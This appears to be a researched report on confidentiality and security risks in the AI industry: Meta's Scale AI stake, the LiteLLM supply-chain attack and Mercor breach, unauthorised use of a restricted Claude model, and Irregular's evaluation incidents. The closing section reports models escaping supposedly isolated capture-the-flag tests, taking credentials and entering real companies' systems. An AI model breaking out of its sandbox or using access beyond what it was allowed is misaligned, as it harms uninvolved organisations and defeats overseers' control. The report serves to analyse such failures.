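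The order against Li shows the limits of what a court can do. It kept him away from generative AI until xAI confirmed the deletion of its confidential information. He could meet that condition for his phones and accounts, but he would still remember how xAI trained Grok 4. If Lin had barred him until that knowledge was out of date, the order would have been close to a non-compete, which California forbids.

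A new employer can reduce the risk by telling candidates not to discuss unpublished work and by keeping a recruit off the project closest to their old one for a few months. Avoiding a lawsuit, which is expensive even for the winner, is a reason to do this, but the employer also gives up some of the expertise it is paying for. The former employer can limit how many projects each person knows about, although RAND's experts said this slows research.

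OpenAI's promise to Apple will face the same difficulty. Copies of 14 employees' devices can show whether the devices contain Apple's drawings and when somebody last opened them, but not whether Tan, who spent 24 years at Apple, rejects a supplier because he remembers what went wrong last time.

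## Meta's investment in Scale AI

A developer can screen the people it hires and take back their laptops when they leave, but it cannot control who buys a stake in its suppliers. In June 2025, Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepared training data for Meta and its competitors Google and OpenAI. The deal involved no hacking or stolen files, but according to press reports, Google made plans within days to take its work elsewhere.

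### The terms of the deal

Scale announced the investment on 12 June. Its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), puts the investment at $14.35 billion and Scale's value after it at more than $29 billion, about twice its value a year earlier. Meta's shares carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). The two companies also agreed to do much more business together.

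Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta with members of his team and became its chief AI officer. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, took over as interim chief executive. Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, so a Meta executive helps oversee Scale even though Meta cannot outvote its other shareholders. Directors usually see accounts and business plans, which can reveal who the biggest customers are and what they are buying.

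### What a data supplier sees

To order training data, a developer has to explain what it wants. Suppose a developer finds that its next model makes mistakes in tax questions. It sends the supplier several thousand questions, two answers from the model to each, and a guide to judging them. The supplier recruits accountants, who mark the better answer and correct its errors, and the developer trains the model on the results. By the end, the supplier has held all of the following:

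| What the supplier handles | Why it needs it | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and grading guides | Workers have to judge answers by the same standard | What the developer counts as a good answer, and which mistakes it is trying to remove |
| Answers from an unreleased model | Workers compare and correct them | How good the next model is, and where it fails |
| Test questions | Experts write and check them | How the developer measures progress |
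| Corrected answers | They are the product | Nothing to infer: a competitor could train on them directly |
| Size and timing of orders | The supplier has to find enough workers | Which skills the developer is paying for, and roughly when it needs them |

*Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus*, an analyst's note from Sacra, gives a similar list and adds product roadmaps. None of this material would let a competitor run the developer's model, because the weights never leave the developer. The plan to improve at tax is useful to a competitor only until the release, when anyone can test the model, but a grading guide or a set of expert corrections stays useful for longer.

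A shared supplier can also compare its customers' orders. If three developers all ask for doctors to work on training data in the same month, the supplier's sales staff can see a trend that none of the three can. A manager can remember that trend without opening a confidential file. Wang was Scale's chief executive while it served Meta's main competitors, so he could draw on a general sense of what they had been buying when he decided what Meta should buy. A promise to keep Meta out of Scale's computers does not cover this knowledge, though nobody has published evidence that he passed on a customer's secrets.

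### Which customers left

Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties with the company, according to five unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). One of them said Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million in 2025. Google spent about $150 million in 2024, or 17 percent of the $870 million in revenue that Verdict reports for Scale. Storyboard18, which relayed the Reuters report, said customers worried about revealing their research priorities and roadmaps to a competitor.

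According to heise online's *After Meta entry*, the same report said that Microsoft was considering a similar step and that OpenAI had decided on one months earlier. But Fortune (2025) reported on 16 June that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said after the deal that OpenAI would keep working with Scale, because companies that shut each other out after every acquisition would slow innovation. Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale.

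The two statements are compatible if OpenAI was already reducing its orders and Friar meant only that it would not stop them overnight. In that case, Meta's stake was not the original reason OpenAI pulled back. Google is a clearer example of a customer that left because of Meta's investment, though the public evidence for its reasons comes from anonymous sources.

### Scale's promises and its open documents

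On 18 June, Lennon and Levinson (2025) wrote in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* that Scale would stay independent, would not merge its operations with Meta's, and would not give Meta access to its internal systems or to customers' confidential information. Droege went further in July, saying that Meta had "no preferential access" to anything, in an interview carried in *Scale AI CEO stresses start-up's independence after Meta deal* (South China Morning Post, 2025).

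*Meta Befriends Scale AI*, by contrast, says the deal gives Meta priority access to Scale's data operations. Priority could mean that Scale's workers handle Meta's orders first, which would delay other customers' orders without giving Meta access to their files. Droege's denial seems to rule out even this preferential treatment. The contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell which description is more accurate.

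Business Insider soon found a more practical reason to doubt Scale's protection of customer data. Scale had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs files that anyone with the link could open, a system contractors called "incredibly janky". According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the reporters went through thousands of pages in 85 documents and found internal instructions, training data and at least seven confidential manuals for Google projects.

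Link sharing violates the principle of fail-safe defaults because it admits everyone who has the address, including a contractor who stopped working for Scale a year ago. Strangers could also edit some of the files, so they might have changed the grading instructions and spoiled the data a developer was paying for. A competitor with the address could have read these manuals without buying a stake in Scale. The exposed projects included those of Meta, which bought 49 percent of the company.

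The reporters' access proves that outsiders could read the documents, but not that a competitor did. No public evidence shows that Meta looked at another customer's data after the investment. Google's departure isn't evidence of this either, because a customer would probably never see signs of a leak and so has good reason to leave without them.

### A customer's choices

A customer in Google's position can stay with the supplier and ask for stronger contractual protections, such as a separate team for its projects, a right to inspect access logs, and a ban on telling the new shareholder anything about its orders. This is the cheapest option and does not interrupt work. But the supplier still sees everything it saw before, and the customer cannot enforce the contract until it discovers a breach. It would then have to prove what a competitor knew and used, which xAI found difficult.

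Contracts can also let a customer cancel if the supplier comes under new control. But a clause that defined control as holding a majority of votes would not have covered Meta's purchase, since Meta bought less than half of Scale and the shares it bought carry no votes.

Another choice is to split the work among several suppliers, so that none sees the whole plan. This does less for secrecy than it appears to. Suppose that each supplier has a 5 percent chance of leaking its customer's material in a given year, and that the suppliers' leaks are independent. With n suppliers and a chance p for each, the chance of at least one leak is

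1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With four suppliers, the chance of at least one leak is about 18.5 percent. If each handles a quarter of the projects, the expected loss is still 5 percent of them, as it was with one supplier. The developer has traded a rare large leak for more frequent small ones, which helps if the main danger is a competitor seeing all the projects together but increases the risk to anything that every supplier needs. If the developer sends all four the same grading guide so that their workers judge alike, the chance of losing the guide rises from 5 percent to 18.5 percent.

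Splitting the work among four suppliers better protects a developer against a change of owner at one of them. If a competitor invests in one supplier, the developer has to move only a quarter of its projects, and the other three already know how to do them. However, the developer has more contracts to manage and gets less consistent data.

The third possibility is to bring the work in-house, which keeps the instructions inside the security perimeter and means no investor can buy a share of the team. But the team has to be large. If each worker cost $100,000 a year, Google's planned $200 million would pay for 2,000 people, each of them an insider who could leave for a competitor. A developer also needs many kinds of expert for short periods, such as a hundred accountants for six weeks, and it makes little sense to keep them all on the payroll. An in-house team is therefore best suited to the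 most revealing work, such as writing test questions for an unreleased model, while suppliers do the routine grading.

### Where the work went

Scale's competitors soon said they had gained from the deal. ARPU, citing Reuters, reports that the head of Labelbox expected "hundreds of millions of new revenue" from departing customers, and that Handshake said demand from leading AI developers had tripled overnight. Both companies had an interest in sounding popular, and neither claim shows how many contracts they won. ARPU also reports that many developers wanted to build their own teams of expert graders.

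If the claims are roughly right, much of the work moved from one shared supplier to others. Handshake spoke of several leading developers, so its staff could make the same comparisons that Scale's could. Sacra's note describes independence as the fastest way to win business after the deal. But an independent supplier can sell a stake to a developer the following year, as Scale did, and hackers can still breach it, as they later did at Mercor, another data supplier.

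Scale survived, but its mix of business changed. Droege said in September 2025 that it was moving beyond data labelling into AI applications and services, with a focus on government, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) reported that Scale hired a new chief executive from Google Cloud in July 2026 and expected its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months. The loss of large data customers may have sped up the change, but governments and other companies were also buying more AI applications.

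### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Two purchases in the summer of 2026 raised the same worry about other companies that many AI developers use. On 3 September, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Over 200,000 companies use the platform. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that Hugging Face would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" and that nobody would need Nvidia chips to use it.

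This promise addresses a different danger from Scale's. Most of what Hugging Face distributes is public, so Nvidia could steal little from it. The sensitive information is what companies keep in private repositories and how they use the site. Chip designers test and tune their hardware there and may be less willing to do so if a competitor owns it, as The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) notes. Huang's announcement guarantees them a choice of hardware but includes no promise about what Nvidia may see. Nvidia could also keep the promise it made and still make models on the platform run fastest on its own chips.

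Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before, and he has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*). As of October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point and a way to hurt competitors, according to Reuters (cited in Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, so nobody has yet been able to test the promise.

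For eleven days in November, it was unclear who would keep Jensen Huang's public assurance. Huang resigned after press reports about his private life, and Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) described doubts about whether his successor would share his enthusiasm for open models. He then returned to the post, according to dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA-Aktie und die Rückkehr von Jensen Huang* (2026). Users of a shared platform who rely on an executive's public assurance rather than a contract have little recourse if the next executive changes course.

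### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI had a contract with Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company. SpaceX had absorbed xAI in February, so a direct competitor of OpenAI now owned the tool. This exposed OpenAI as a supplier. Cursor passes programmers' requests to OpenAI's models and returns the answers, and an owner who kept those answers could use them for distillation.

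The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would cancel, proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, and said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives two reasons for distrusting Cursor's new owner. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, Musk admitted that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its own models.

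This is stronger evidence than Google is known to have had against Meta, because it concerns actual use by a company that now shares an owner with the supplier's partner. But it concerns past conduct by another route, and OpenAI did not allege that anyone had taken its models' answers through Cursor. OpenAI also had other motives for taking a hard line, since Musk had spent years suing it and had lost in court only in May.

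Anthropic made the opposite decision about Cursor under its new owner. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic reportedly rents data centre capacity from SpaceX, so it had more to lose from a dispute than OpenAI did. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5 percent of the tool's traffic.

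Even after the cutoff, OpenAI's answers could still have appeared in Cursor, a program that SpaceX owned. Programmers could have connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor for chat and some other functions, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). Their requests would have gone to OpenAI outside its agreement with Cursor.

Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that on 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access to its models without setting a new date. SpaceX renamed Cursor Grok Build at the end of the month. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in Grok Build and adds Astra, its most capable model, which it had planned to withhold. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections for the use of the models and their outputs.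 Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

OpenAI has not explained why it now trusts a partner it distrusted in August. Clubic relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its planned stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a data centre customer, but notes that nothing confirms them. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by both teams. This suggests that software enforces at least some of the protections. The companies have not described any such software, or said how OpenAI would find out if SpaceX trained Grok on its models' answers.

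## The breach at Mercor

A security breach at a data supplier can put its customers' secrets at risk, just as selling a stake to a competitor can. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers have included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. It therefore handles similar material to Scale. In March 2026, hackers inserted malicious code into a piece of free software that Mercor and thousands of other companies used.

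The software, LiteLLM, is an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models in one format. It gets more than 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog. It is a tempting target because a program that calls AI services has to hold the keys to them, and the same computer often holds keys to databases and cloud accounts.

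### How the poisoned software spread

The attack moved from one organisation to the next through software that each of them trusted:

1. A hacking group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a program that checks other software for security flaws.
2. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically when it built new versions. The tampered copy took the credentials that LiteLLM used to publish its releases.
3. The attackers used these credentials to publish two poisoned versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public store of software written in the Python language.
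4. Computers that ran either version sent the passwords and access keys stored on them to a server that the attackers controlled.
5. The attackers collected keys from Mercor, among many other companies, and an extortion group called Lapsus$ later offered Mercor's data for sale.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) presents the link to Trivy as the company's belief, because the investigation was still under way.

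LiteLLM dates the poisoning to 24 March at 10:39 UTC. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) and an early lawsuit both give 27 March. An independent record rules out the later date, since Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026) warned a public security mailing list about the poisoned software on 25 March. The mistake may come from LiteLLM's own report, which has "Last updated: March 27" at the top.

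LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer blamed three weaknesses in how the company built its software (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). Every step of the build ran in one shared environment, the publishing credentials were stored there permanently, and the build was not restricted to a particular version of Trivy. Trivy is a scanner, which needs to read code but does not need the credentials to publish it, so LiteLLM had broken the rule of least privilege.

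PyPI blocked the poisoned versions after about 40 minutes. In that time the attackers filled a 153-gigabyte archive, which the security company Hudson Rock later obtained. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) traces its contents to 2,488 corporate domains. The files include almost 119,000 sets of data from the automated machines that companies use to build and test software. These machines often reinstall their components each time they run, so they can pick up a poisoned version within minutes.

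Mercor's credentials are in the archive. Hudson Rock thinks the credentials gave access to Mercor's accounts for project management, data processing and Anthropic's models, and that the attackers "likely" took them from configuration files and build machines. This makes LiteLLM a plausible way into Mercor, but it doesn't prove that Lapsus$ used the credentials. Mercor held its keys to Anthropic's models as a customer, so a thief could have used them to run Claude at Mercor's expense but not to enter Anthropic's internal systems.

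### What Mercor confirmed and what Lapsus$ claimed

Lapsus$ advertised Mercor's data on Telegram on 30 March, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach*. Mercor confirmed the next day that the LiteLLM attack had affected it. Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) recorded this as the first confirmed disclosure by a victim. The disclosure came a week after LiteLLM was poisoned, and it is unclear when Mercor first noticed the intrusion.

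In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) reported that Mercor confirmed the breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. Mercor said it had moved promptly to contain the breach and had brought in outside investigators, but it did not answer her questions about Lapsus$.

Lapsus$ claimed to have about 4 terabytes of data. The Next Web divides this into 939 gigabytes of source code for Mercor's platform, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. The article presents the total as Mercor's own finding, but attributes the breakdown to the hackers and court filings. Two days later, TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported that Mercor had not confirmed the claim. An extortion group has a reason to exaggerate, but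 Lapsus$ did publish samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

The amount of data stolen is a poor guide to what the developers lost. By the hackers' own figures, most of it was Mercor's code and recordings of its job applicants. A 100-page grading guide, at 3 kilobytes a page, would be less than a ten-millionth of 4 terabytes. The Next Web, citing Wired, reports that the breach may have exposed how developers select their data, how they tell workers to label it, and parts of their training strategies. Mercor had not confirmed any of this by early April.

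### How the developers responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated, according to Wired's report. A Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause to the *Wall Street Journal*, and it was still in force on 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI kept its projects with Mercor running while it looked into whether the hackers had reached its training data.

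Less is known about the other two customers. The Next Web wrote on 4 April that Google was understood to be assessing the breach and that Anthropic had not commented publicly on its exposure. The article's summary mentions an investigation at Anthropic, but the body gives no details.

A pause keeps new material away from a supplier that may still be unsafe, but it does nothing about the copies that hackers already have. Lapsus$ was reportedly auctioning those copies. A competitor could have bought them, though there is no public evidence that one did.

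A developer that bought the files from the extortion group would be in a much weaker legal position than OpenAI was over Xuechen Li's job interview, because it would have sought out a competitor's files and would have every reason to know they were stolen.

### The contract workers

Mercor's workers may have lost more than its customers, because a company can replace a stolen access key in minutes, while a worker whose identity documents are for sale may face fraud for years. The stolen data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 current and former contractors and customers. That number is believable, since Mercor hired many people. Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts the total at about 30,000 contractors in 2025 alone.

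The lawsuits allege that the breach also exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. The screenshots could show a developer's grading guide if a worker had one open. Software that monitors contractors is a reasonable control against insiders, but if Mercor kept the images, it was also making extra copies of its customers' instructions.

Many of these workers could not have judged the risk. Mercor did not tell them whose AI they were training, according to a *New York Magazine* report cited in Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*.

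Plaintiffs filed the first lawsuits in the federal court in Northern California on 1 April, the day after Mercor confirmed the breach. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven proposed class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected. The claims include negligence, breach of an implied contract and unjust enrichment, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*. Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe, a law firm looking for clients, said in its *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026) that Mercor had not reported the attack to state attorneys general by 9 April.

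Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* reports that, in one of the suits, five job applicants and workers are suing Mercor, LiteLLM and Delve, a start-up that had handled LiteLLM's compliance certifications. The plaintiffs rely partly on an Illinois law that requires employers to get consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. If the negligence claim against LiteLLM succeeds, companies that publish open-source software may owe a duty of care to people they have no direct dealings with.

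Plaintiffs also allege that, before the breach, Mercor shared data from their computers with customers, used recorded interviews to train AI, and trained customers' models on material that other companies may own. The last of these would be a leak between companies without a hacker. Mercor said it would "strongly dispute the speculative claims" in court. The number of victims and the list of exposed data are also unproven, because they come from the plaintiffs' complaints, which were at most a few weeks old in late April.

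### Unauthorised users of Claude Mythos Preview

Material from the breach may have helped outsiders access Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most restricted models. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, because it was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to enable dangerous cyberattacks. Members of a private online forum were using the model the same day, according to a Bloomberg report cited in ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026).

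The group used the access that one member had through work for an Anthropic contractor, and guessed where the model was hosted, partly from information leaked from Mercor. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group had access. The evidence that the Mercor leak helped is weaker, because it rests on what a member of the group told Bloomberg. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* also links the guess to Mercor, but relies on Bloomberg's report.

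Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems or gone beyond the outside supplier's environment. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied this in its reported statement. It is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed the group before Bloomberg's story appeared about two weeks later.

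The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless jobs such as building simple websites. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes these as tests, and ETV Bharat says the members stayed away from cybersecurity tasks to avoid attention. If that is right, monitoring for dangerous requests would have missed the group.

Nobody has reported that the model's weights left Anthropic. Two-party control and egress limits protect the weights, but someone with a working account can use the model without having them. The relevant control is least privilege. If the contractor's account was not supposed to have access to Mythos, the system should have refused it even when the user knew where to look. If the account was supposed to have access, the failure was letting other people use it, and the leaked information mattered less.

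If Bloomberg's source is right about Mercor, outsiders used the leaked material within eight days of Lapsus$ offering it for sale, though they were hobbyists and not a competing developer.

### Three developers and one supplier

The breach put several competitors' secrets at risk at once because they all used the same supplier. Suppose that three developers buy training data, and that hackers breach any given supplier with a probability of p = 5 percent a year. If each developer has its own supplier, and the breaches are independent, the chance that all three lose data in the same year is

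p³ = 0.05³ = 0.000125, or 0.0125 percent.

Suppose three AI developers use separate suppliers, and each supplier independently has a 5 percent chance each year of a breach that exposes its client's data. The chance that at least one developer loses data in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.05)³, or about 14.3 percent, and the chance that all three do is 0.05³, or 0.0125 percent. If all three use one supplier with the same 5 percent risk, and a breach exposes all its clients' data, both chances are 5 percent. The expected number of developers that lose data is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 a year in either case.

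Separate suppliers may still depend on the same software, as thousands of companies depended on LiteLLM. Suppose each supplier's risk is still 5 percent, but in 2 percent of years a poisoned component hits all three together. The remaining risk, about 3.1 percent for each supplier, stays independent.

| Arrangement | At least one developer loses data | All three lose data | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
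| Three independent suppliers | 14.3% | 0.0125% | 0.15 |
| Three suppliers with a common component | 10.7% | 2.0% | 0.15 |
| One common supplier | 5% | 5% | 0.15 |

If all three developers share a supplier, they all lose data once in 20 years rather than once in 8,000, or 400 times as often as with independent suppliers. If they use different suppliers that rely on a common component, this happens 160 times as often as with independent ones. A developer that changes supplier to avoid sharing one with its competitors may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

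The arrangement makes no difference to a developer that cares only about its own secrets, because its risk is 5 percent in every row. It might prefer the common supplier, because a breach there would also hurt its competitors. The arrangement matters more to everyone else, because a thief who breaches the common supplier can compare three developers' methods and combine the best of each. A newcomer could then catch up with the whole industry from one theft.

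This calculation assumes that a shared supplier is as likely to be breached as each independent one, but its risk could be lower or higher. A supplier with three large customers can afford better security than a small one. If it cut its risk to 1 percent, the expected number of developers losing data would fall to 0.03, although all three would still lose data together 80 times as often as with independent suppliers. But a shared supplier is also a more valuable target, so it may attract more capable attackers.

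### Fixed versions and short-lived keys

A company can avoid most poisoned updates by pinning, which means fixing the exact version of every component it installs. In March, LiteLLM told customers who ran its official packaged image that they were safe because the image used pinned versions. A company has to pin indirect components too, since many programs install LiteLLM only because another component needs it, and their owners may not know it is there.

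Pinned software gets no security fixes until somebody updates it. One compromise is to wait before installing any new version, as Dholakia and Jaff chose to do for LiteLLM's own build. A one-day wait would have been enough in March, when the malicious versions were available for 40 minutes. However, waiting works only if somebody else finds the malicious code first, and delaying every update also delays urgent fixes.

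Using fewer components also helps. In May 2026, another campaign put malicious code in more than 170 software packages, including one from the French developer Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service and had never installed the package.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage after a theft. Lapsus$ advertised Mercor's data six days after the poisoning, so keys that expired within an hour would have given a thief very little time to use them. But the poisoned LiteLLM also installed a back door, and an attacker who still has access to a machine can take each new key as it arrives.

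A long-lived key left LiteLLM open to an attack later in the year. After March, LiteLLM had separated the stages of its build, signed its releases and restricted publishing to an account tied to one laptop in its office, as IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes. On 21 October, an attacker still published a poisoned version, 1.107.0, through LiteLLM's own release system.

Early press accounts blamed a software flaw and credentials left in log files, but LiteLLM corrected this two days later. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that the company accidentally put a master key in a public code repository on 27 May. It quickly removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. The attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the mistake. A key that expired after 90 days would have stopped working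 in August.

The master key gave access to an internal tool for proposing changes to code. That tool held an access token with the full permissions of an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, far more than the tool needed. The attacker used this token to obtain the tokens of two more engineers.

Approval by a second person then failed. LiteLLM had relaxed the rule about the office laptop that week so that any two engineers could issue urgent repairs. The attacker started the release under one stolen identity and approved it under another. Two-person approval works only if a different person is using each account, so each person has to prove who they are with something a hacker cannot copy, such as a physical key. Even the laptop rule might not have stopped the attack, since, as Jensen and Wang point out, the attacker could have used the owner's token to switch it off.

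The poisoned version had a valid signature because LiteLLM's own system signed it. A signature proves where software came from, but not that it is safe. This time the official packaged images were poisoned too, including those labelled "latest". The Python package was available for 104 minutes and the images for about two and a half hours, according to the times in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Customers who had set their systems to stay on an earlier version were again safe, as were those who waited a day before updating.

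### Less data at the supplier

Pinning and short-lived keys make a breach less likely or shorter, but how much a thief can take depends on what the supplier has kept. According to the hackers' figures, interview videos and identity documents made up almost three quarters of the data taken from Mercor. A supplier could delete most recordings after deciding whether to hire someone, though it has to keep some records for tax and for disputes about pay.

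Developers can ask for the same treatment of their own material. A contract can require the supplier to delete grading guides when a project ends and to refer to customers and models by code names in its messages. According to Bloomberg's source, the information the Mythos group found useful was a naming scheme for unreleased models, which looks harmless on its own.

A developer could go further and keep the guides and the model's answers on its own systems, where the supplier's workers could read but not store them. A breach at the supplier would then expose little beyond the workers' personal data. But thousands of temporary workers would need accounts on those systems, and a contractor's access reportedly let outsiders use Mythos. So each account would have to give access to only one project and expire when the work was done.

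## Irregular, a testing contractor used by several developers

Developers give some contractors access to unreleased models themselves, to test how well the models can hack. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company with about 50 employees, does this testing for clients including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Between July and September 2026, all four disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests. Irregular had left a test network connected to the internet when it should have been sealed off.

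The boundary around the test failed, and this harmed organisations that had no part in the test. None of the four disclosures mentions a leak of a developer's weights or training methods.

### Why developers hire testers, and what access they need

A developer has to know what a model can do to choose the right safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company uses outside partners because they offer more varied exercises than it could build alone and because their assessments are independent. Independence matters because a developer that wants to release a model has an interest in a reassuring result.

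The usual exercise is capture the flag, in which the tester hides a piece of secret information, the flag, on a machine and the model has to break in and find it. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* recommends this format for narrow skills, such as finding a flaw in a program, and describes larger tests that simulate a network. The tests last days or weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, and Irregular sometimes sets an impossible task and scores the methods the model tries.

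The tester also needs some of the model's safeguards turned off. Developers normally run classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, and these would hide what the model could do for someone who got around them. In the tests that went wrong, Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring. For a test in June 2026, OpenAI gave another outside tester, METR, a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and access to the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026).

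METR used the model through an API, a connection for sending requests and receiving answers, so it did not need the weights. But the controls that protect the weights don't limit what the model does on the tester's network. With the classifiers off, that network's isolation is the main protection for everyone else.

A tester with several clients also learns things those clients would like to know about each other. During 2025, Irregular tested OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 as well as several Claude models. Its staff could have known which company's next model was better at hacking before either was released, much as Scale's sales staff could compare developers' orders. There is no public evidence that Irregular passed one client's results to another.

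### Four disclosures

The disclosures began on 21 July, when OpenAI announced that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. Irregular was not involved in this attack, which OpenAI (2026) describes as separate from its Irregular case. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) is therefore too broad in attributing all the incidents known by early August to Irregular's environment.

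The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which the model had entered real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic says all three incidents happened within Irregular's environment or while a model was interacting with it. In the most serious, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) says Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, but does not link it to Irregular.

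OpenAI's case involved one website. Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, the day the technology news site The Information reported it. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Information reported that Meta's model also altered the other company's internal environment, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

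Google was the last developer to confirm an incident. On 18 September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*, it said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, using passwords it had guessed or credentials it had found online. Anthropic's first cases date from April, although TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* suggests that Google's may have been the earliest.

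| Developer | Date of the tests | How the developer learned | Public disclosure | Organisations entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July | 3 |
| OpenAI | Not published | Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | 1 |
| Meta | Not published | Irregular, late July | 5 August | 1 |
| Google | May | Irregular, late July | 18 September | 3 |

The last column adds up to eight organisations, but the true number could be smaller. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described an exercise in which the fictional target had the same name as a real company or website. If Irregular gave several clients the same exercise, their models may have attacked the same victim. The developers have not named the victims, so outsiders can't check.

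### Who set up the network and who watched it

For Anthropic's tests, Irregular built the environment and, in at least one exercise, named the fictional company. Anthropic wrote the instructions, telling the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Each company relied on the other's work being correct, and Anthropic blames the open internet connection on a "misunderstanding" between them.

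Some evidence suggests that the misunderstanding went beyond one faulty setting. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The source also called the tests "typically internet-enabled", whereas OpenAI says they were meant to be isolated. If the people involved held these conflicting beliefs at the time, an engineer at Irregular could have deliberately left the internet connection open while the client told its model it had none.

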